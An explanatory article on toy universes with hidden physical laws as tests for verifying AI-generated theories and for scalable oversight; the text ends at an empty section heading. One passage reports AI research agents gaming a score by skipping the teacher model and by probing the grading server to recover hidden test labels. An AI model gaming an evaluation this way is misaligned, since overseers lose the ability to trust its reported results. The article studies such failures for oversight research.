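# Toy universes with known laws as tests for checking AI-generated theories

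## What a toy universe is and why it could test human oversight

AI systems have begun to propose methods and theories that the people deciding whether to rely on them could not always have produced. If a chemist asks an AI why a catalyst works and gets an explanation no chemist had thought of, there is no known answer to compare it with. A toy universe is a small simulated world whose builders write its laws, hide them, and let an AI system or a person work them out from experiments or observations. Because the builders know the true laws, they can say whether an explanation of that world is right. So far researchers have used toy universes mostly to find out how good AI systems are at discovery. The same worlds might also show how well people can check what an AI has discovered. This is a question in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more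 capable AI.

### A research problem with a built-in score

On April 14, 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an experiment that brings the problem close. As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) recounts, researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for future AI that outstrips them. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

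$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}$$

$P_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's performance after the weak model has taught it, $P_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's own performance, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000.

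Nobody had to understand the agents' methods to calculate that number. The test questions had known answers, and a server outside the agents' workspace compared the agents' predictions with those answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call such a task "outcome-gradable". Anthropic chose the task for that reason and concedes that most alignment problems are much less neat.

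Even in this setting, agents found ways to game the score. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and skipped the teacher. Agents also recovered hidden test labels by changing a single prediction and watching whether the PGR rose. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entries. A high score in one setting also did not reliably predict success in another. The best method scored 0.94 on math problems but 0.47 on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was within the noise.

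Anthropic says this could lead to "alien science", meaning results that people find very hard to verify or that contain corruptions they would struggle to catch. That has not happened yet. Wen and colleagues could follow what their agents had done, and understanding and checking a method took them far less time than inventing it would have. But they already describe one method as alien. It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels fit best with the strong model's internal representation of similar examples, and it scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if developers reward agents for outcomes alone.

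Most theories have no PGR. A proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof, and a test suite can run a program. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-made discoveries are trustworthy where such a checker decides what counts. They also ask what could do the checker's job in fields that have none. At present, often very little can. Of the 24 working AI research systems they examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which outsiders need to reproduce a run. Even a reproducible run can come with a wrong explanation. One of their examples is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, after which other scientists questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

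### Builder, agent and overseer

A toy universe supplies the missing answer key because its builder writes the law into the code and so knows it for certain. The discovering agent, an AI system, experiments in the world and then proposes a law and an explanation for it. The overseer, a person or a weaker AI, must accept or reject that explanation without having seen the true law. The builder can then compare the overseer's verdict with the truth. Sandwiching, an established way of testing non-expert overseers, depends on experts who know the answers, whereas a builder only needs to have written the world.

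To see how the grading works, suppose the world contains one street lamp, and a program called the simulator computes whether the lamp is lit at each minute. The hidden law is that the lamp comes on when daylight drops below a certain brightness. An agent watches for two weeks of clear June evenings, sees the lamp come on at about 9:40 each time, and proposes that a timer turns it on at 9:40.

The builder has held out a third week of June, which the agent never saw, as a test. The timer theory gets nearly every minute of that week right, so its predictive accuracy is high. But it fails at mechanism recovery, which requires the proposed law to have the same form as the hidden one, because the lamp has no timer. A December afternoon or a thunderstorm at noon would expose the mistake, but the held-out week includes neither.

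The agent is only partly to blame. Observations from clear evenings in June cannot distinguish a timer from a light sensor, so this is a problem of identifiability. An agent able to intervene could cover the sensor at midday and find out within a minute. The agent's success therefore depends heavily on which experiments the builder allows and which of them the agent thinks to run.

Scoring the forecasts takes only arithmetic, but scoring a written explanation requires reading it. Builders often give that job to an LLM judge, a language model that compares the explanation with the hidden law or with a rubric listing what a correct explanation must contain. For the lamp, a rubric might give half the marks for naming daylight as the cause and half for the threshold. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents both by their errors on held-out particles and by an LLM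 judge's mark.

### Artificial universes before language models

Psychologists used this design decades before AI researchers did, with people as the discoverers. In 1977 and 1978, Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney published experiments on how people test hypotheses in a simulated research environment. *When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, describes the 1978 version, which had nine screens and 27 objects of different shapes, sizes and brightnesses. Invisible boundaries around two-thirds of the objects deflected any particle that reached them. People could fire a particle from any spot in any direction, and had to work out what governed its path. Half of them had been taught at length the value of trying to refute their own ideas. Most looked for confirmation anyway, and the few who readily dropped a hypothesis when evidence contradicted it finished further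 from the laws than they had started.

Garavan and his co-authors then built a harder universe, with 55 objects spread over an area of 25 screens. Twenty undergraduates in science and mathematics each had two hours in it and ran 120 experiments on average. Eight rules governed the particles, and more important rules were worth more points.

| Rule | Points | Students who found it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
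| Invisible fields around most objects deflect particles | 8 | 10 |
| Grey objects have no field | 5 | 8 |
| Fields are circular and centred on their object | 3 | 3 |
| A field does nothing to a particle fired from inside it | 3 | 4 |
| Particles leave at a tangent to the field | 2 | 4 |
| A field can reach onto a screen that does not show its object | 2 | 0 |
| Each field deflects a particle only once per experiment | 1 | 0 |
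| Fields have a radius of 150 screen units | 1 | 6 |

Nobody worked out all eight, and half the students missed even the basic fact about fields.

Two raters, who did not know which instructions a student had received, scored each written account against the list of rules, much as an LLM judge in current benchmarks scores answers against a rubric. The students also looked at fifteen drawings of a particle's path and judged whether each path was correct. Those who had received no special instructions averaged 9.25 out of 25 points for their written rules but judged an average of 11.3 of the 15 paths correctly, compared with the 7.5 expected from guessing. They had some sense of how particles moved but could state only a fraction of the rules behind the motion.

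Students told to generate rival hypotheses and try to falsify them did worse on both measures, with 3.35 points and 8.2 paths. Garavan and colleagues suspect that the instructions overloaded the students and made them give contrary results too much weight, so they sometimes dropped promising ideas too early. This explanation is based on watching the sessions, and twenty students is a small sample. "Try to prove it wrong" is also the obvious advice to give an overseer, but it might not backfire there, because an overseer would be testing someone else's finished theory rather than their own half-formed guesses.

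Having the right variables in mind early on seemed to matter most. One student pictured the objects as solid bodies and the particles as balls bouncing off them. When the angles came out wrong, he decided the balls must be spinning, and later that the objects were. People may find the task easier when somebody has already picked out the variables. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), fourteen people received the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods as unlabelled figures, and four found Kepler's third law.

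Four decades after the first artificial universe, *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2018) replaced the students with a program. In its "mystery worlds", a ball moves across a plane divided into regions, each with its own force, such as gravity, a spring or an electromagnetic field. The program could not run experiments. It received only the ball's successive positions and had to find both the regions and the law in each.

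It did this by training several small theories at once, with a loss function that gave most weight to whichever theory already predicted a given point best, so that each came to specialise in one region. It then looked for simpler versions of what it had learned. The program priced every number in a theory by roughly how many bits it takes to write down. A fraction $m/n$ costs $\log_2[(1+|m|)\,n]$ bits, so 3/2 costs 3 bits, while 1.4999917, treated as an arbitrary decimal at the program's usual precision, costs about 33. If the fraction fits the data about equally well, the program takes the fraction. In one region it had learned coefficients such as 1.99999999 and −0.99999994, and this step turned them into

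$$x_{t+2} = 2x_{t+1} - x_t + 0.010882$$

Rearranged, the equation states that the ball's horizontal step grows by 0.010882 every time, which is constant acceleration, as under gravity.

Wu and Tegmark counted a world as solved only if the program recovered every whole number and fraction in the law exactly, and every irrational number to within one part in ten thousand. The program solved 92.5% of 40 worlds. An ordinary neural network of similar size solved none, although its typical mean squared error, about 0.0001, would count as decent forecasting in many settings. The program failed the same standard on a harder set of worlds, in which a charged double pendulum swings through two electric fields. Its forecasts there were typically no better than the ordinary network's, even though it was better at telling the two fields apart. Grading on forecasts alone would have ranked the ordinary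 network below the program in the first set of worlds and equal to it in the second, without revealing that the network had found no laws by the stricter standard.

### Grading the agent and grading the overseer

All of these studies tested the discoverer, and whoever did the marking already had the answers. Garavan's raters had the list of rules, and Wu and Tegmark could compare the program's numbers with the ones they had put in. An LLM judge with a rubric also has the answers, so its job is closer to comparing two texts than to deciding whether a theory is true. Without a rubric, it has to decide that for itself. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, an AI chemistry assistant, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator.

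An agent's score therefore indicates very little about how well an overseer can check its work. Suppose an agent finds the true law in 90 worlds out of 100. An overseer who accepts every explanation unread will be right 90 times, and so will one who reads each explanation carefully but is fooled by all ten wrong ones. A third overseer accepts the 90 correct explanations and rejects the ten wrong ones. Only the third can check the agent's work, but the agent's score is 90 in all three cases.

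## DiscoverPhysics: twenty-two worlds with unfamiliar forces

DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark that Wiemann and colleagues released in May 2026, grades only the discovering agent. It scores the agent's explanation separately from its forecasts, so its results can show how closely good forecasts and good explanations are linked.

DiscoverPhysics consists of 22 small worlds in which particles push and pull on one another under unfamiliar laws. The agent has to work out which quantities matter as well as the laws themselves, and some of the particles may be invisible. NewtonBench, an earlier benchmark, alters published laws but leaves little doubt about which quantities matter.

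### How a session works

A simulator adds up the forces on each particle from all the others, moves every particle a tiny step, and repeats. The force that particle B exerts on particle A acts along the line joining them, and its strength is

$$F_{\text{B on A}} = f(r, q_A, q_B, t)$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the two particles and $t$ is the time. The builder chooses the function $f$, which is the core of the hidden law. Each $q$ is a set of charges, meaning properties that determine how a particle takes part in a force, as mass does in gravity. A particle's source charge sets how strongly it acts on others, and its response charge sets how strongly others act on it. A particle with no source charge is a pure probe, which responds to forces without exerting any. Because the two charges can differ, a world can break Newton's third law, under which two bodies always exert equally strong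 forces on each other.

The agent's instructions say that the laws may differ from ours, but not how. In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent can place test particles and choose their starting positions and velocities, the times at which to measure them, and, in some worlds, their charges. The simulator returns the results with 5% random noise on the positions. The agent can also write a candidate law with unknown constants and call a fitting tool, which finds the values that best fit the data so far. The tool adjusts only these constants, so if the equation has the wrong form, the tool still returns the best fit for that form, and the only warning may be an error that stays large.

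At the end, the agent submits a short explanation and a Python function that computes where particles will go. The function may leave up to five constants unspecified. The scoring program fits these constants to the agent's data, then tests the function on particles the agent never saw.

### What the worlds hide

Eleven of the worlds are public, and Wiemann and colleagues keep the other eleven private to protect the test. In the public "yukawa" world, the attraction between two particles fades exponentially with distance, an effect physicists call screening. In "ether", a central attraction acts on the particles, and space itself pushes them steadily in one direction. In "dark_matter", twenty visible particles and ten invisible ones pull on five probes. In "three_species", the thirty fixed particles belong to three hidden kinds with strengths of +1, +3 and −2, so one kind repels the probes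 while the others attract them.

The force in the "oscillator" world weakens with distance as $1/r$, and its strength follows a cosine in time, so attraction turns into repulsion and back every four time units. Wiemann and colleagues describe two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 that differed only in their random seed. In the first, the agent noticed the probes' velocities swinging back and forth, measured for longer, and found the law after four rounds. In the second, it guessed a plain $1/r$ force from the early motion, then ran shorter and shorter experiments, which were too short to reveal the oscillation. It grew confident and submitted the wrong law after five rounds, with eleven rounds left.

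### The two scores and the pass rule

The predictive score is a normalised mean squared error:

$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{1}{V N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_n - \mathbf{x}_n \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_n$ is a particle's true position, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n$ is the position the submitted law predicts, $N$ is the number of positions compared, and $V$ is the variance of the true positions. A perfect law scores 0, and always guessing the average position would score about 1.

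For the explanation score, an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the agent's text from 0 to 10 against a rubric that a human expert wrote for that world. The benchmark then rescales the grade to between 0 and 1. In the yukawa world, a full-mark answer must describe exponential screening, put the screening length between about 1 and 4 units (the true value is 2), and identify which of the agent's two adjustable numbers is the source's strength and which is the probe's inertia. An answer that recognises the screening but misses such a detail earns 7 to 9 points. An answer that mistakes the force for an ordinary power law, in which force is proportional to a fixed power of the distance, earns 4 to 6.

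An attempt passes if its normalised error is below 0.1 and its explanation score is at least 0.9. Wiemann and colleagues concede that both cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so they also report the averages.

### The first results

They ran 11 models five times on each of the 22 worlds. Two models were far ahead of the rest.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean explanation score | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
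| Normalised error (geometric mean) | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Worlds passed on a single attempt | 26.4% | 21.7% |
| Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | 50.0% | 36.4% |

None of the other nine models passed more than two worlds in five attempts.

In the dark-matter world, neither of the two leading models proposed hidden particles in any attempt. Opus 4.7 once measured a pull 6.7 times as strong as the visible particles could account for, but attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In the three-species world, all ten attempts gave every particle the same strength, although in two of them Opus had found signs of the differences and discarded them as overfitting.

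An agent can also find the right law and still fail on the forecasts. In a world with an inverse-square attraction, four of GPT-5.5's five attempts found the correct force. They failed because one held-out particle travels straight through the source, where the formula gives an infinite force, and the submitted code handled this differently from the simulator. In one case, the code sent the particle more than 250 units away.

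### Choosing where to measure

An invented example shows why the choice of experiments matters so much. Suppose the hidden force at distance $r$ is $e^{-r/2}/r$. (The real yukawa world uses a more complicated formula, because it has only two dimensions, but its force fades in a similar way.) An agent measures the force at $r=1$ and $r=2$ and fits a power law, $A/r^n$. With two constants to adjust and two measurements to match, the fit is perfect:

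$$A = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607, \qquad n = 1 + \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 1.72$$

| Distance | True screened force | Fitted power law | Power law ÷ true force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.51 | 31.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.056 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 0.0278 | 3.3 |

A third measurement at a distance of 1.5 would not reliably separate the two laws, because they differ by only 4% there and a little noise would hide the difference. At a distance of 6 they differ by a factor of 3.3, but the force is weak, so the agent also has to wait for a measurable movement. In two time units, a particle of unit mass released from rest would move about 0.02 units under the true law and 0.06 under the power law. In ten, it would move about 0.4 and 1.5 units, respectively. Measuring very close to the source would also separate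 the laws, and the force there is strong.

So the agent should work out what each surviving theory predicts and measure where the predictions differ most. An overseer checking the agent's work could do the same. A perfect fit between 1 and 2 is poor evidence for the power law, however many points it includes, and an overseer who knew this would ask for a measurement at 6.

In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works this way. It keeps up to six rival theories, gets a prediction from each, and then runs the experiment for which the predictions differ most. In the yukawa world, the surviving theories' predictions agreed at long range but differed by a factor of 2.39 at a distance of 0.01. The agent measured there and found that the force departs from the screened formula very close to the source. The departure probably comes from the small softening term that Wiemann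 and colleagues add to keep their simulator stable. If so, the agent found a real feature of that world that nobody intended as part of the puzzle. When Zhao and colleagues made the agent choose its experiments at random, its mean explanation score fell from 0.75 to 0.47 and its normalised error rose from about 0.0003 to 0.1.

Wiemann and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ordinary agents, which either chose the starting positions of their test particles or were given random ones. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose, and Opus gained more. The open-weight models did about equally well either way, so they seem to gain little from being able to design experiments.

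### The best predictor and the best explainer

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error and Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score. With budgets of 2, 4 or 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 led on both measures. Its explanation score and pass rate did not improve significantly beyond 4 rounds, though its prediction error kept falling. Opus 4.7 improved on every measure as the budget grew, and its explanation score exceeded GPT-5.5's only at 16 rounds.

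Wiemann and colleagues think this is because GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants, while Opus more readily changes its picture of the world. The curves fit this interpretation, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 clearly leads in prediction, while the gap in explanation, 0.61 against 0.59, is within the margin of error.

DiscoverPhysics also used Opus 4.7 to sort failed attempts on the public worlds by cause. Opus attributed 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures to never considering the right kind of law, which fits the paper's interpretation. But it attributed 8 of its own 30 failures to experiments that could not separate rival theories, compared with 1 for GPT-5.5, and 3 to misjudging when to stop experimenting, compared with none for GPT-5.5. The sorting also covered only attempts whose forecasts missed the threshold, so it excluded the attempts that the interpretation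 is about, those that predicted well but explained badly.

### Later scores

Three later papers report improvements, each from adding a method to an existing model, and each under somewhat different conditions.

Zhao and colleagues kept the limit of 16 rounds. Their paper describes all 22 worlds, but every five-attempt pass rate it reports is a multiple of 1/11, which suggests that they ran only the public ones. EvoSCM also includes a list of standing checks for two-particle worlds, such as scanning at least an eightfold range of distances and, where possible, varying the starting time. These checks are good practice, but they are also what an agent needs to identify the worlds with screened and oscillating forces, so some of the gain may come from the researchers' knowledge of the public worlds' laws.

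Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested EpiCompass, which keeps a running record of the evidence for and against each hypothesis, in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They used the 11 public worlds, three attempts instead of five, and a different judge, Gemini-4-Argon. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed twice as many worlds with EpiCompass as without it, even though its mean explanation score fell slightly. Its normalised error fell from 0.121 to 0.012, so the extra passes probably came from better forecasts.

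In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) introduced HExA, which lets an agent carry lessons from earlier sessions into later ones. They kept Opus 4.6 as the judge and tested the agent on 15 random seeds it had not practised on. But the agent appears to have practised on the same world, so the lessons may contain much of the answer. Simply retrieving records of past attempts raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on the oscillator world from 0.52 to 0.82, nearly as high as HExA did.

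| Model and added method | Worlds | Explanation score, without → with | Pass rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, EvoSCM | Probably the 11 public | 0.52 → 0.75 | 27.3% → 63.6% (five attempts) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, EvoSCM | Probably the 11 public | 0.64 → 0.79 | 63.6% → 72.7% (five attempts) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass | The 11 public | 0.54 → 0.51 | 18.2% → 36.4% (three attempts) |
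| Claude Sonnet 5, HExA | Oscillator | 0.52 → 0.85 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, HExA | Circle (a ring of particles) | 0.58 → 0.92 | – |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from the original study, because GPT-5.5 without any added method passed 36.4% of worlds in that study and 27.3% in Zhao and colleagues' rerun.

One side experiment by Zhao and colleagues is closer to an overseer's situation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much weaker model, passed no worlds by itself. When given GPT-5.6 Sol's finished theories, it passed 63.6% of the worlds in five attempts. A weak model can evidently use a theory it could not have found, but this score does not measure whether it would have noticed a wrong one.

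### A judge that knows the answer

Unlike an overseer, the judge in DiscoverPhysics has the rubric, so it only has to recognise the right answer when it is worded differently, though it can still get this wrong.

The judge is a Claude model, so it may favour other Claude models. Wiemann and colleagues point out that it scored GPT-5.5's explanations above those of Opus 4.7 at three of the four round budgets, which a judge biased towards its own family would be unlikely to do. This rules out a large bias. A small one could still have been too weak to overturn GPT-5.5's lead at the lower budgets but enough to decide the order at 16 rounds, where Opus 4.7 led by only 0.02. They also cite GPT-5.5's better prediction error as reassurance, but a program calculates that error, not the judge. They accept that the concern remains and would prefer to average over several judges. Yu and colleagues switched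 to a Gemini judge, but this does not settle the question because they tested different models.

The judge does not always follow the rubric either. In one sample attempt on the yukawa world, a DeepSeek model proposed an attractive force proportional to $1/r^{1.5}$. A generic power law should earn 4 to 6 points under the rubric, but the judge gave it 3.

A more troubling case comes from the "fractional" world, where the force follows from a modified version of the equation behind ordinary gravity, with an adjustable exponent $\alpha$. In two dimensions, this gives a force proportional to $1/r^{3-2\alpha}$. The open-weight model Qwen 3.5 proposed an inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16, and its forecasts were almost perfect. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 on the grounds that it described an ordinary force and missed the unusual equation. But the ordinary force in two dimensions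 is $1/r$, as in the benchmark's own "gravity" world. If $\alpha$ is one half, the force is exactly inverse-square with a constant of $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$. Wiemann and colleagues quote the same theoretical value when they discuss a failed attempt on this world. In that case, Qwen had found the right force and lost half the marks for not describing it in the rubric's terms.

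## Right predictions from a wrong law: simulated orbits and Synthetic Universes

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict their positions, but he could not explain the orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravitation that also applies to tides and the flight of cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law.

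The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with 109 million parameters. Vafa and colleagues trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. It received the bodies' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. In solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

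### Searching the network for a law of gravity

An AI agent can write its theory down, but this network only outputs positions, so Vafa and colleagues had to infer its theory from its behaviour. They reasoned that a learner's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from very little data. Under Newton's laws, a solar system's future depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 points labelled by a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network organised orbits by their state, the copies should have treated similar states alike. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

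The researchers also trained the network to output the gravitational force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its answers for the other points were poor. They then repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated systems and passed the network's answers to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$. From five samples of solar systems the program returned five different formulas, including

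$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any set of numbers, so these formulas are better evidence that the network's answers follow no simple law than that it has learned five strange ones. The method did work when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions, recovering Newton's law all five times.

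That comparison favours the simple predictor in one respect, because the force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from its path. Two of the other tests avoid this problem. For our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements. The network still did badly in both tests.

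An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a network can forecast well despite such failures. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network that only has to predict the next move can ignore details of the board that don't affect which moves are legal. Similarly, a network that only has to predict an orbiting body's next position may not need to represent the force acting on it.

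Language models did little better in a small test. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2025, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the latter numbers were forces. For a single planet, the whole law is that the force multiplied by the squared distance from the star is constant. Most of the models' estimates for the other 440 times were poor.

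### A reply: how much of the past the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins are unrelated, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from the network's representations of the symbols had an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force.

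Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not snowball. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100, their internal activity encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two, the force came out at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions are enough in principle because, over a short interval $\Delta t$,

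$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Wu and Tegmark's program found an equation of the same form, with a constant in place of the last term.

The networks with longer context, which were closer to Kepler's laws, made better forecasts than the networks that encoded Newton's force. Someone choosing by forecast error would therefore have picked the Keplerian networks.

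The reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent the force, but the conditions were favourable. Every star in Liu and colleagues' data pulled equally strongly. In Vafa and colleagues' data the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass, and two positions are not enough to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, but someone studying an unknown law would not know how many it needs. Their readout shows that the network contains information about the force, but not that it would apply that information to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

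The same gap appears in AI controllers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three kinds of controller on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Each controller contains an internal model that predicts the effects of its actions. The researchers ran these models forward and compared the results with what the controllers inferred from the real observations. None of the controllers solved its tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. For one, trained on 30 tasks, performance on a task did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of its internal model.

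### Familiar laws and their altered twins

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) studies agents that do state a law. Its benchmark, Synthetic Universes, pairs a familiar law with a close variant. Gravity, for example, falls off as $1/r^2$ in one world and as $1/r^{2.3}$ in the altered version. The agent receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to report the law. Unlike an agent in DiscoverPhysics, it cannot run its own experiments.

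An agent that reports $1/r^2$ in the familiar version may have worked it out or simply remembered it. In the altered twin, memory points to the wrong answer. Chauhan uses a standard formula from probability theory to describe how much evidence it should take to overcome that memory. It works with the odds $O$, meaning how many times more probable the altered law is than the familiar one:

$$\ln O_{\text{after}} = \ln O_{\text{before}} + \ln\frac{p_{\text{altered}}}{p_{\text{familiar}}}$$

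$O_{\text{before}}$ and $O_{\text{after}}$ are the odds before and after seeing the data, and each $p$ is the probability of the data if the corresponding law is true. The altered law becomes the more probable one when the sum, called the log-odds, rises above zero.

Suppose the agent's prior odds favour $1/r^2$ over $1/r^{2.3}$ by a thousand to one, so that $\ln O_{\text{before}}$ is −6.9. If each independent measurement is twice as probable under the altered law, it adds 0.69 to the log odds, and ten measurements make the altered law slightly more probable than $1/r^2$. Measurements that are equally probable under both laws add nothing, however many there are. Nobody can directly observe a language model's prior odds, so Chauhan treats the formula as an idealisation and looks only at which law the agent reports at the end.

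### Two checks and four outcomes

A program applies two independent checks to the reported law. The first runs the law forward and compares its forecasts with a held-out continuation of the same motion, then with a motion that starts from new conditions. The error is the root-mean-square gap between forecast and truth, divided by a scale that the benchmark fixes in advance, and it resembles the square root of the error in DiscoverPhysics. The law must meet a cut-off of 0.10 in both comparisons.

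The second check compares the reported formula with the hidden law over a fixed range of inputs, without using the forecasts. To pass, the formula must closely match the law's values and have the right shape, such as an exponent near 2.3. Rearranging the formula algebraically does not affect the result. DiscoverPhysics uses an LLM judge for this part of the grading.

Twenty trials produced a law that the program could read:

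| | Right law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts passed | 4 | 6 |
| Forecasts failed | 3 | 7 |

Two of the four answers that were right on both checks came from familiar worlds, which Chauhan included as controls. In the altered worlds, only two of the 18 readable answers were right on both.

The results for the altered worlds differ sharply from one world to another. These counts include two answers that the program could not read.

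| World | Familiar law | Altered law | Forecasts passed | Law recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force ∝ $x$ | Force ∝ $x^{1.3}$ | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force ∝ $1/r^2$ | Force ∝ $1/r^{2.3}$ | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Force ∝ $v$ | Force ∝ $v^{1.6}$ | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Force ∝ $\sin\theta$ | Force ∝ $\sin\theta\,(1+0.4\lvert\theta\rvert)$ | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Conservation | A conserved quantity | Under review | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
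| Coupling | An interaction between two bodies | Under review | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Chauhan planned 60 trials and had graded 22 at the time of writing, all with a single agent built on Claude Code. Only two of the 22 used a familiar law, one for the spring and one for gravity. That is too few to show whether familiarity misled the agent, which might have done just as badly on the familiar versions. Chauhan claims only that an agent can forecast well without finding the right law, and a few clear cases are enough to establish that.

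### Drag: the wrong law passes

In one of the altered drag trials, the agent fitted the drag exponent to the data and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported linear drag, with an exponent of 1, because that law was simpler. Linear drag had an error of 0.0228 on the continuation and 0.0840 on the new starting conditions, so it passed both forecasts. It failed the second check because its exponent was 1 instead of the hidden law's 1.6.

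An invented example shows how a law this different can pass. Suppose an object slows down at a rate of $v^{1.6}$, and an agent proposes a rate of $0.783v$. The proposed law gives the right speed at time 1 if the object starts at speed 1.

| Time | Start at 1: true speed | Start at 1: linear drag | Start at 10: true speed | Start at 10: linear drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
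| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

For the slower object, the speed predicted by linear drag is never off by more than 9% of the starting speed. Both laws bring the object almost to rest, so the error stays small even in a long forecast. The mistake is obvious at once with the faster object. Linear drag predicts that an object takes the same time to lose half its speed however fast it is moving, but under the true law, an object moving ten times as fast takes about a quarter of the time.

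In Chauhan's trial, the error was nearly four times as large on the new starting conditions as on the continuation. The new conditions may have begun to show that the law was wrong, but they didn't go far enough to make it fail. Someone who saw only the two errors would have had little reason to object to linear drag, but the 1.54 was there in the agent's working. Wrong laws like this could be useful for testing overseers.

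A pendulum trial had a similar result. The agent reported $\ddot\theta = -1.539\,\theta$, which leaves out both the sine and the added correction. Its forecast errors were only 0.0016 and 0.0068, but the equation failed the second check, which covers a wider range of angles than the forecasts did.

### Gravity: the right law fails

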